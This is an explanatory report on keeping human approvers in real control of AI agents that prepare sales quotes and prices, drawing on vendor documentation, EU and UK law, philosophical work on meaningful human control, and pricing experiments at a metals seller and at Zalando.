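# Human oversight of AI-assisted sales decisions: how to keep approvers in control of quotes, prices and customer emails

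## How a sales approval works when an agent prepares the deal

Companies that sell to other companies seldom charge the list price. When a customer asks for an offer, a salesperson works out the products and the price, and an approver, someone with the authority to approve a discount of that size, must agree before the offer goes out. The written offer, which sets out the products, quantities, prices and terms, is called a quote. Companies take approval seriously because a quote is hard to take back. Annie Wright, in *Configure, Price, Quote (CPQ) Software Explained*, a page for the sales-software company Salesforce, calls it a commercial commitment that flows into contracts and billing.

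Software companies now sell AI agents for this work. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out several steps, such as reading the customer's record, building the quote and drafting the accompanying email. In most of these products, a person still approves the deal. But that person now receives a finished proposal that perhaps no colleague has thought through, and human oversight depends on whether they can find a mistake in it and stop it.

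### From request to signature

In this invented example, a firm sells software by the seat, which is one person's right to use the product. A customer writes to ask for 200 seats. The list price, before any discount, is $600 a seat, so the order starts at $120,000. The salesperson then applies a discount. The firm gives a 22% volume discount on orders of at least 250 seats. An order of 200 seats gets 12% off, so the customer pays $105,600.

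Margin is the price minus the cost of supplying the product. Suppose a seat has a list price of $600 and costs the firm $300 to supply. A 12% discount lowers the price to $528 and the margin to $228, while a 22% discount lowers them to $468 and $168. The extra ten points cut revenue by about 11% but margin by about 26%, so a discount that looks modest to a salesperson can alarm the finance department. To protect margin, companies set a floor price, the lowest price that policy allows without an exception. If policy allows discounts of up to 25%, the floor for this seat is $450.

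Many companies keep these rules in quoting software, known as CPQ ("configure, price, quote"). Configuring means choosing products that work together and adding whatever else they require. The software then applies prices and discounts and produces the quote, using customer details from the company's customer relationship management (CRM) database.

The quoting software also holds the table of who may approve which discount. At the invented firm, salespeople may approve up to 15% themselves and managers up to 25%. Each line of the table is an escalation rule, which determines which proposals must go to a person, and to whom. In Salesforce's approval software, a rule has at least one condition, such as a partner discount above 20%, and an approver or group of approvers. Non-standard quotes go to the deal desk, a team that reviews their price, terms and risk. Some quotes need more than one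 approver. *Set up quote approvals*, documentation from the sales software maker HubSpot, gives an example in which a sales manager approves first, then a sales director, then a lawyer, and nobody needs to act until the person before them has approved.

This process is older than AI agents. A legacy IBM platform put a quote on hold when its discount broke a rule, and recorded the reason in the quote. Once the quote is approved, the salesperson emails it to the customer, who asks questions or negotiates. If the quote changes, it may need approval again. After the customer signs, the order and invoice follow.

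An approval table shows who may grant a 22% discount, but that person still has to find out whether the customer qualifies for it.

### What the agent takes over

Agents now start work from the customer's request. Oracle's *AI Agent for Product Extraction* describes a tool, introduced in release 26B of Oracle's quoting software, that picks out the products listed in a customer's PDF. In its first-quarter 2026 release, SAP added a function to Microsoft Outlook that turns an email and the deal record into a quote in a few clicks, which the seller then reviews and sends. For manufacturers, who can receive requests with hundreds of technical requirements, Tacton offers an assistant that turns the customer's documents into a proposed configuration. A separate engine checks the proposal against the engineering rules, and experts can see what the AI chose and why before they approve it. All three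 descriptions come from the vendors.

A salesperson can have an agent build a quote by typing a sentence or two. In Salesforce's tutorial *Build Your First Agentforce Quoting Agent*, the learner types a request for 15 headsets at a 15% discount, and the agent creates the quote. The learner then changes the discount to 10% with another sentence. In HubSpot's *Generate quotes with Breeze Assistant*, the assistant first shows an outline and produces a draft for the quote editor only after the person corrects or confirms it. If the request names no template, the assistant uses the one it used most recently for that person, which is convenient but can easily put the wrong standard text into a quote. Zuora's *Use Sales Rep Agent to create or update a quote* describes much the same conversation, as does Conga's *Quote Agent Overview*. Conga's agent can also reprice quotes, change line items and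 renew a customer's existing products, but Conga restricts this early version to test environments.

Wright separates suggesting a discount from deciding whether it is allowed, as several vendors do in some form. A seller may ask the agent what discount to offer on a renewal, and the agent may suggest one based on the customer's history and similar deals. In Wright's view, fixed rules should determine whether policy allows that discount, whether it needs approval and from whom, and AI should never guess at the answers. DealHub's *Agentic CPQ* makes a similar division, with suggestions based on past deals inside fixed floors and approval thresholds. Oracle's *Quote Generation Supervisor Agent* has a broader role, coordinating configuration, pricing and policy checks. Oracle claims that the resulting quotes are complete, accurate and compliant, but gives no error rate.

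Fixed rules stop only the mistakes that somebody has written a rule for. Suppose the invented firm's agent drafts the quote for 200 seats with a 22% discount and gives "volume discount" as the reason.

| | As the agent drafted it | Under the firm's price rules |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 200 | 200 |
| List price per seat | $600 | $600 |
| Discount | 22% | 12% |
| Price per seat | $468 | $528 |
| Total | $93,600 | $105,600 |
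| Who may approve it | Manager | Salesperson |

If the firm had stored its volume tiers as a rule and the agent had taken the discount from there, the software would have refused 22%. In the Salesforce and HubSpot examples, however, the discount enters the quote as a percentage in a typed request, and it can pass the threshold checks even if the reason given for it is wrong. The 22% discount is above the salesperson's 15% limit, so the software sends it to a manager, who may approve it because it is below 25%. The routing has worked as designed, but the quote is still $12,000 too low. Stopping it now depends on whether the manager has the information and time to see the mistake and the standing to refuse it.

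The approver can use an agent too. HubSpot's *Manage quote approvals* describes how she can ask the AI assistant which quotes are waiting, open an overview with the line items and the reason for approval, and approve from there after one confirming click. In Wright's example, an agent can show a manager that a quote needs approval because its discount exceeds a 10% threshold and its payment terms are not standard. That is useful, but it only explains why the quote needs her approval. A manager could read a similar, accurate explanation for the 200 seats and still not learn about the 250-seat tier.

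After the quote is approved, the AI in the Salesforce tutorial drafts the customer email from it, and a person reviews the draft. Oracle sells AI-written quote summaries that a salesperson can pass on to the customer. The agent in HubSpot's *Set up and use the closing agent* answers the buyer's questions about a quote without a salesperson, using files the seller has supplied. It hands over to the quote's owner or a team when it detects that it needs human help, and HubSpot cautions that its answers may contain errors. SAP's *Deal Closing Assistant* includes an agent that automatically converts an accepted quote into an order, so nobody would check the price again before the order was created if the approver and the customer had both missed an error.

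Vendors promise large time savings. Wright cites Salesforce research in which creating quotes takes 17% of sales time. Bhaskar Roy of the automation company Workato says in Frontier Enterprise's interview *From 40 minutes to 4* that producing a quote now takes three or four minutes instead of 30 or 40, and that deal desks no longer receive the poor drafts they used to send back. Salespeople seem less sure about quality. The consultancy BCG, which itself sells AI services, surveyed 400 sales representatives and managers in the United States about AI in sales generally. More than four in five sellers named inaccuracy and poor data integration as obstacles to using AI tools. BCG reports that people therefore double-check the output, which reduces the time saved. If Roy's figures hold, an eight-minute review takes about twice as long as the drafting, so the slow part of the process moves from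 the salesperson to the approver.

### Advising, proposing and acting

Companies use these agents under three arrangements, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

When an agent only advises, nothing happens until a person decides to act. The "Research" type of Microsoft's Sales Close Agent works this way. It gathers customer records, emails, meeting notes and web research on a deal and flags risks, such as a buyer who has stopped responding. The seller can act on these findings or ignore them.

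When an agent proposes a deal that a person must approve, the proposal waits for that person's decision. A quote for 200 seats, for example, stays in the manager's queue until she approves it, changes it or sends it back.

When an agent acts within limits and a person monitors it, the message or price goes out without waiting for approval, and the person has to notice trouble and step in. The "Engage" type of the Sales Close Agent, meant for large numbers of simple deals, contacts customers, recommends products, answers objections and guides the buyer to the purchase. Microsoft labels both types of this agent as preview features, which it does not intend for live business use. *Use agents in Dynamics 365 Sales* describes the same choice in Microsoft's agent for sorting potential customers, which can either just research them or also write to them. Microsoft says that when the agent writes,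 it can email hundreds of potential customers at once and hand those who show interest to a salesperson.

BCG divides selling with AI into augmented, assisted and autonomous selling. The autonomous category matches an agent acting within limits fairly well. The other two cover mostly advice and clerical help, so there is no separate category for deals that an agent proposes and a person must approve. BCG would give agents more freedom with small accounts and routine sales, and keep people closely involved with large strategic customers.

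A firm can think it works under one arrangement while handling many of its quotes under another. In HubSpot's example of an approval workflow, quotes that don't meet the criteria for requiring approval go through without it. Approvers also cannot approve their own quotes, so the software drops the requirement when a quote's author is the only designated approver. If the salesperson reads such a quote before sending it, at least one person has checked it, but if they send it unread, the agent is in effect acting within limits.

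An AI model can also make the approval decision, as Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes. Its example concerns staff expenses rather than quotes. Claims above $5,000 go on to a manager, but smaller claims that the AI approves are final without a person seeing them. When the model cannot reach a decision, the request passes to the next stage by default, so it matters whether a person handles that stage. Microsoft recommends that workflows for financial transactions and other sensitive cases reach a human stage.

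### Automation bias and the weekly queue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's proposal without checking it enough. The manager who sees 22%, reads "volume discount" and approves has accepted a wrong proposal, which psychologists call an error of commission. If the discount is right but the agent left out the installation the customer asked for, every line on the screen is correct and nothing on it gives the manager a reason to stop. Approving that quote is an error of omission. This is arguably harder to guard against, because she would have to know what should be on the quote or check the customer's request.

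The invented firm's agent drafts 500 quotes a week. Ten of them, including the quote for 200 seats, contain a material error, which is a mistake that would cost the company or the customer enough to matter if the quote went out. Three approvers each have 10 hours a week for review, and a careful review takes 8 minutes, so they can carefully review only 225 of the 500. An approver who opened quotes at random would find, on average, 49 sound ones for every bad one. These conditions encourage habituation, the decline in attention to a request that a person has seen and approved many times.

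Suppose that in one week the approvers do read or skim everything, and stop or correct six of the ten bad quotes. Their catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that they stop or correct, is 60%. Suppose they also send back 20 of the 490 sound quotes, or about 4%. Each of these false refusals takes up a salesperson's time and may annoy a customer. An override is any decision to change or refuse what the agent proposed, so the week had 26. Twenty of them were mistakes, and four bad quotes went to customers, but a sales director who saw only the total might conclude that the approvers were alert.

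The director of a real firm could not do this calculation, because nobody there knows which ten quotes are wrong. Some errors turn up months later in a billing dispute, and others never do. To measure the catch rate, the firm needs to plant known errors in the approval queue and withdraw them before they reach a customer.

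## What makes an approval real human control

A firm that has not yet measured its catch rate can still check whether its approval process enables approvers to stop a bad quote.

The question of what makes human control real came up earlier in the debate over autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners called for "meaningful human control" because a soldier's presence somewhere in the process guaranteed very little. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), cites the example of a person "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Such a person may lack the information or options to influence the outcome, or may influence only the parts that matter less. She may also be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

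### Five conditions a firm can check

These failures suggest five conditions for real human control over sales approvals. The approver needs the relevant facts, the skill to judge them, enough time, and the authority to refuse without penalty, and their decision must affect what happens.

The relevant facts are the ones an approver needs to tell a wrong quote from a sound one. For the quote of 200 seats, the manager needs to see that the customer ordered 200 and that the 22% discount starts at 250. A screen that shows those two numbers side by side meets the condition. If a screen instead shows the margin, the customer's purchase history and a fluent paragraph from the agent about the volume discount, it looks more informative, but she can't see the mistake. To test this, the firm can take a quote it knows is wrong and check whether the approver has access to anything that contradicts it.

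Approvers need enough time to review each quote carefully. The invented firm's three approvers have 30 hours a week between them for 500 quotes, or 3.6 minutes per quote, but a careful review takes 8. The software sets no deadline, but every extra minute a manager spends on one quote leaves less time for the others. The approvers would have enough time if the firm sent them no more than 225 quotes a week, or gave them about 67 hours a week between them to review all 500.

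A skilled approver knows both the prices and how the agent works. A manager who used to build these quotes by hand and knows the agent takes the discount from a typed request, not the price rules, has a reason to check the volume tier. A sales director who has just arrived from another division may be more senior and have completed the company's AI course, but still not know what 200 seats should cost.

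Authority is harder to judge from an approval table. The manager has the authority to refuse if she can send a quote back on the last day of the quarter and nothing happens to her when the deal slips. If her bonus depends on the quarter's sales, and she must justify each refusal in writing but can approve with one click, the table gives her the same power, but using it can reduce her bonus and takes more work than approving.

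Her decision must also come early enough to change the outcome. If the software holds the quote until she approves it, she can refuse it and have the customer receive a corrected offer of $105,600 instead. If the agent has already emailed the customer a price of $93,600, the firm may find it hard to withdraw. She also lacks control if the software releases quotes automatically after 24 hours, or if a salesperson can resubmit a refused quote to a more lenient manager.

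A firm can't make up for a missing condition by doing better on the others. An expert who has all the facts but no time to read them will miss errors, and so will a novice who has plenty of time.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to leave the house, so the process behind her behaviour doesn't respond well enough to reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she chose to decide that way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both ideas from one person's mind to a whole system of people, software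 and screens.

Their first requirement is called tracking. The arrangement must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, including in circumstances that didn't occur. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and for the volume discount it comes to two conditions:

- If the order qualified for the discount, the process would grant it.
- If the order did not qualify, the process would not grant it.

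The quote for 200 seats fails the second. The agent also prices an order for 300 seats at 22%, with the reason "volume discount", and the manager approves it. This price is correct, but if she would have accepted the same reason for 200 seats, the process doesn't track the size of the order, and her review isn't why the price is correct. The paper has a similar example, an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It classified every new picture correctly, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A long record of correct approvals is therefore weak evidence of control when most of the quotes were already correct before review.

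Tracking is a property of the whole arrangement, and the reasons tracked can be those of designers or policy-makers rather than the approver's. A stored price rule that refused the 22% while the manager was at lunch would track the finance department's reasons for having volume tiers. It also matters whose reasons count. If a sales director knowingly orders the agent to break the price policy to win an account, the quote tracks his reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result because they consider control necessary for good conduct but not sufficient.

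The other requirement, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. This requirement can go unmet even when everyone means well. In the paper's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

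The quote for 200 seats can easily fail in the same way. The administrator who set up the agent knows that it copies the discount from the request, but assumes that managers check it. The manager knows that she is responsible for the price, but assumes that the software has checked the tier. Each has half of what tracing requires, and the company loses $12,000 because nobody checks the discount.

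The account has weaknesses as a test for sales decisions. It concerns moral reasons, and a software discount seldom raises serious ones. It doesn't specify how much responsiveness is enough, on the expectation that the answer will vary with the setting. Tracing is also fairly easy to satisfy on paper, because it requires only one well-informed person anywhere in the chain, even someone who never sees a quote. The five conditions are stricter about the approver, but the account is better at showing when the fault lies somewhere other than with the approver.

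### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, contains the most detailed legal description of an overseer. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires companies that use such a system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

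Article 14 also requires the system to enable its overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when it makes recommendations for people to decide on. This is a modest requirement, since a manager can know all about automation bias and still approve the 22%, and the article sets no review time per case or minimum catch rate.

Most business quoting falls outside these rules because it is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Two entries on the list are related to sales, however. The first covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. The second covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. A software firm that scores a self-employed designer before letting her pay in instalments should check the first entry, even if it thinks of her as a business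 customer. Article 6 exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile individuals by using automated processing of their personal data to evaluate them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including both of these, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

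### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

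Breaking this rule can be expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, nearly 2% of its worldwide turnover for 2025, according to *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has appealed.

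In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a loan application, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA replied, in effect, that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

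The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that had calculated it would avoid the duties for automated decisions because it had not formally made a decision.

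Suppose a vendor's tool scores a seller's self-employed customers from 1 to 100, and the seller's deal desk refuses instalments to everyone below 40. A member of the deal desk signs each refusal, but the score has very likely determined the outcome, and it may itself count as the decision. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. A firm could start assessing its own reliance by counting how often its staff depart from the score.

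### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with effect from 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Companies may now make significant automated decisions about people in more circumstances, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

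The Act does not define meaningful involvement, though ministers may do so by regulation. For now the fullest explanation comes from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The draft text of the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, lists what the person involved should do and have:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
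- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The list is close to the five conditions, but it does not mention enough time or freedom from penalty. The ICO describes it as non-exhaustive, so a firm would be unwise to ignore those two. The reviewer must meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the company should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If the invented firm's 500 quotes were significant decisions about individuals, and its approvers carefully reviewed 225 and approved the rest without real review, the other 275 would probably count as solely automated.

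The ICO's draft also differs from the view of the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who hold that a system can be under human control because it carries out its designers' reasons. The ICO does not count design as human involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. But when a system mechanically applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO treats the result as that person's decision rather than the system's. A fixed volume discount would arguably count as a person's decision too, but a price would not if an agent set it by working out what a particular consumer might be willing to pay. The ICO names dynamic pricing among the practices that may significantly affect people's choices.

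The ICO's guidance is still a draft. Its overview page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), describes it as open to consultation and as a basis for a later statutory code of practice. In a draft impact assessment from May 2026, the ICO reported evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The ICO has also begun to address AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO said in an October call for evidence that it expects companies to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent can do with personal data. In November William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, said the responses would inform guidance due in spring 2027. His announcement, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection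 responsibilities* (Malcolm, 2026), concerns agents for consumers.

### Where the law leaves ordinary business sales

The EU and UK rules on automated decisions protect individuals. The quote for 200 seats goes to a company, so a discount on it is not a decision about an individual, even if the quote names the employee who asked for it. How the rules apply depends on who the customer is and what the system decides.

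| What the system decides | Article 14 of the EU AI Act, once it applies | EU and UK rules on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A discount for a company | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| Payment terms for a self-employed person, based on a credit score | Probably applies to the scoring system | Probably apply if nobody meaningfully reviews the result |
| The price of life or health insurance for an individual | Applies | Probably apply if nobody meaningfully reviews the result |
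| A personal price for a consumer buying other goods | Usually does not apply | Depends on how much the price affects the person |

So these laws don't require anyone to approve quotes in ordinary sales between businesses, and they don't set a standard for approval. The invented firm could let its agent send all 500 quotes without approval and not break these laws, though it would still be bound by contract law and its promises to customers. If it wants approval to give people real control, it has to set its own standard, and the ICO's list is a reasonable place to start.

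### Who takes the blame

Requiring a human approver can also do harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone. Elish argues that operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, as a crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only whether the valve had been signaled to close.

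The manager who approves the $93,600 quote could be blamed in much the same way. Her screen showed a discount and a reason but no volume tiers, and she had 3.6 minutes to decide. When the finance department finds the missing $12,000, the log will show her name and the time she approved the quote. The ICO sensibly advises keeping a record of human involvement, but that record could serve mainly to document who was at fault.

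Ben Green (2022) takes the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that requiring oversight makes matters worse, because it leads people to believe a faulty system is safe to use and shifts responsibility from the agencies that adopted the system to the staff who operate it. Green wrote about governments, but a sales director makes the same mistake by buying an unreliable agent because "a manager approves everything".

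A signature may not settle who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that if an operator could not do what she should have done, through no fault of her own, responsibility may lie with the people who designed or maintained the system. Operators have a duty to check whether the system lets them do their job, and designers must make that check possible. A manager who has never seen a volume tier on her screen should therefore ask for one, and if the firm refuses, it is largely responsible for the next error.

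In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak from strong automation bias. An operator shows the weak form, which they associate with negligence, if she follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is readily accessible. She shows the strong form if she has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway, deferring to it when she should have used her own judgment. An error is not automation bias if no contrary evidence was available, and they would also exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. By that standard, the manager was negligent only if she could easily have checked the volume tiers and had time to do so.

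This reply addresses who deserves the blame, but Elish's point is about who gets it, and a firm may blame an approver who doesn't deserve it. The reply helps only if the firm writes down beforehand what its approvers can see and how long they have, so that the record of a bad approval includes those conditions as well as the click.

Green would also require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence, before putting it into service, that people can oversee it in the way proposed. Before its agent drafted any live quotes, the invented firm would have to show that managers with that screen and 3.6 minutes could find a wrong volume discount. If they could not, the firm would have to change the screen, the workload or the agent.

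## Deciding which prices need a person

A firm can give its approvers more time for each quote by sending them only the quotes where a person makes a difference. Most research on how to choose those quotes compares the profit from a machine's price with the profit from a person's.

A person can improve a machine's price if she has information that it lacks and weighs that information correctly. Chen, Hu and Li (2022) use the example of a filling-station manager who doubts an algorithm's price. He may be able to improve it if he knows what a competitor charges and the algorithm has no data on that. Psychologists call these "broken-leg" cases, after a 1954 example from Paul Meehl. A model may predict well whether a man goes to the cinema on a given night, but not on the night after he breaks his leg.

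People also see special cases where there are none. Unlike a fixed formula, a salesperson may cut the price for a customer who sounds annoyed but would have paid in full, or price the same order differently on Monday and Thursday.

### An experiment at a metals seller

*Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, 2024) tested machine-generated prices at an American company that sold aluminium and steel to machine shops and small manufacturers. The company cut metal to order and had no price list, so its 17 salespeople priced every quote themselves.

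In their working paper, the researchers built a statistical copy of each salesperson. They used regression on past quotes to estimate how the salesperson's margin depended on the cost of the metal, the weight of the order, the customer's buying history and other recorded facts, which together explained about two-thirds of the variation in margins. The copy calculated what that salesperson would normally charge, rather than the most profitable price, because the researchers left out whether customers had accepted the prices.

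The experiment ran for eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes with 4,142 lines, where a line is one product on a quote. The salesperson entered her own price first. The system then picked about 60% of the quotes at random and emailed her the copy's price next to her own. She could accept it, keep her own or type in another. For the remaining quotes, she got a similar email without the copy's price, so any benefit from a second look would appear in both groups.

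Profit averaged $105.11 a line when salespeople saw the copy's price and $94.16 when they didn't. The working paper and the published abstract both report this $10.95 difference as 11%. If the advice had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. Profit on accepted lines hardly differed between the groups, and the gain came from customers accepting more often, 50.2% of lines compared with 43.3%.

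Salespeople mostly ignored the advice. They moved their price towards the copy's on 19.5% of lines when they could see it, and on 14.1% when they couldn't. One said they had already considered everything. Salespeople followed the advice less after a day with many sales, which may be a sign of overconfidence.

The size of the gain is hard to explain because salespeople changed so few prices. When they kept their first price, customers accepted 51.9% of lines in the group with advice and 45.4% in the group without, even though the advice hadn't changed the price customers saw. Salespeople may have changed the prices they trusted least, which would explain part of the gap, and chance may explain some of the rest. The experiment is good evidence that advice helped this company, but other firms can't count on an 11% gain.

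A copy can do better than the salesperson it imitates because it is more consistent. The copies' margins varied less from line to line than the salespeople's. Bonuses caused some of the salespeople's inconsistency. Salespeople earned a larger share of profit after they reached a monthly target, and late in the month those still short of it charged lower margins. Their quotes earned $170 on average, compared with $206 after they passed the target. The copies' formula ignored the bonus, and the copies' margins stayed almost the same.

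Salespeople sometimes seemed to know better. On 101 lines they moved the price in the opposite direction from the advice, and customers accepted more than half of those prices. That fits the broken-leg idea, but the sample is small and the salespeople chose the cases themselves.

### Splitting quotes between people and the model

The company did not let the copies set prices by themselves, so the researchers simulated what would happen if it did. They used past quotes to estimate how likely a customer was to accept a given price, then calculated the expected profit on 11,621 later quotes under several arrangements.

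| Who sets the price in the simulation | Expected profit compared with salespeople alone |
|---|---|
| The copy, for every quote | 4.9% higher |
| The copy if the two prices are close, the salesperson if they are far apart | 6.7% higher |
| The copy for 68% of quotes and the salesperson for 32%, as chosen by another model | 7.8% higher |

These percentages come from the working paper. The published abstract says only that the model outperformed the salespeople on most quotes and that the split earned significantly more than either alone. The split behind the 7.8% figure was tested only in a simulation. Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024), a summary of the research, credits a "hybrid" with more than 10%, but that figure comes from the experiment, in which salespeople saw advice on quotes they had already priced.

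The model that divided the quotes used each quote's recorded features to predict whether the salesperson or the copy would earn more on it. Salespeople did better on quotes with several lines or with unusually high or low weights or costs, while the copy did better on ordinary ones.

The 6.7% rule is simpler. It treats a small difference between the two prices as noise and a large one as a sign that the salesperson knew something relevant. A person must still price every quote, so the rule saves no work, but it suggests that a firm should take large, deliberate changes more seriously than small adjustments. The working paper cites similar research on sales forecasts, where large corrections to a statistical forecast helped and small ones didn't.

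Who gets the difficult quotes also matters. The company's chief executive had rated most of the salespeople by expertise. In the simulation, replacing salespeople with their copies added $14.85 a quote for the less expert and $5.21 for the experts. Handing selected quotes back to people added another $3.42 for the less expert and $9.17 for the experts.

The simulation is weaker evidence than the experiment because its results depend on the estimate of how customers respond to prices. People would also add less to a better model. A single model that pooled the habits of all the salespeople earned about 6.6% more than they did, nearly as much as the split. Columbia Business School recommends having people price quotes for new customers, but the data behind the original copies excluded customers with only one quote. The data also excluded orders above 8,000 pounds in weight, which managers often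 priced, so the study doesn't show whether a model should price a firm's largest deals.

### Zalando's overrides

At Zalando, the European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets the prices, and category managers can override it with a deeper discount when they disagree. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how the algorithm forecasts each product's weekly demand in each country at 15 levels of discount. It then picks the discount that should earn the most, within limits such as a maximum price change per week. Each manager follows one part of the fashion market. During the study, their overrides made up about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

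A pricing manager must approve these overrides for each country, but she approves or rejects them in batches that can contain thousands of products. She checks whether the overall discount suits the country's business constraints and doesn't consider individual prices. That may be a sensible check on the total, but she can't find one bad discount this way. If the manager at the invented software firm approved a week's quotes in one batch because their average discount was below 15%, the $93,600 quote for 200 seats would go out with the others.

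To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers blocked some at random and compared the results. They started with the half they expected to be worse, which covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. To identify that half, they used the company's forecasts to rank the overrides by the difference in expected profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's price. The category managers did not know about the experiment.

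Over 15 days, blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profit was low to start with. When the researchers split these products into two groups by the predicted quality of the override, one group would on average have lost money with the discounts.

A larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override, good or bad.

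| Effect of blocking overrides | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | Almost none | 4% lower, not significant | 4% lower, not significant |
| All products with an override | 14% higher | 38% lower | 13% lower, not significant |
| Products with a better-than-median override | 14% higher | 51% lower | 32% lower |
| Products with a worse-than-median override | 14% higher | 21% lower | 11% higher, not significant |

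In Huelden and colleagues' experiments, blocking all overrides reduced revenue from the products that had an override, but across the whole range the drop could have been chance. The clearest result is that the company earned less when the researchers blocked the better overrides. The evidence for blocking the poor ones comes mainly from the smaller experiment, because the gain in the larger one was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

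Huelden and colleagues believe that the company's own forecasts could pick out the good overrides because of the algorithm's safety limits. Sometimes a deep discount would pay, according to the forecast, but a limit stops the algorithm from choosing it, while a category manager can exceed that limit. If the researchers are right, some of the human contribution came from relaxing cautious limits rather than from knowing things the forecasts leave out, and Zalando might have gained part of it by changing the limits.

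The poor overrides happened because category managers set one discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm varied its discounts between markets. Pricing so many products country by country would have been too much work for the managers. Interviews also suggested that managers overrode prices because they couldn't see how the algorithm had reached them.

Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount on fashion. A discount on a coat that loses money this week may still be worthwhile if the coat would otherwise sit in a warehouse until spring.

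### When discretion helps and when it hurts

Local staff did better in car lending. In *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, Phillips and colleagues (2015) studied a lender whose salespeople could adjust prices set by head office. They estimated that the adjustments raised profit by about 11%. The figure from the metals experiment was the same, but that gain came from a model's advice improving on people's prices. Phillips and colleagues also calculated that a central system optimised with data could have earned up to 20% more than the lender actually did, so the value of discretion depends on how good the initial price is.

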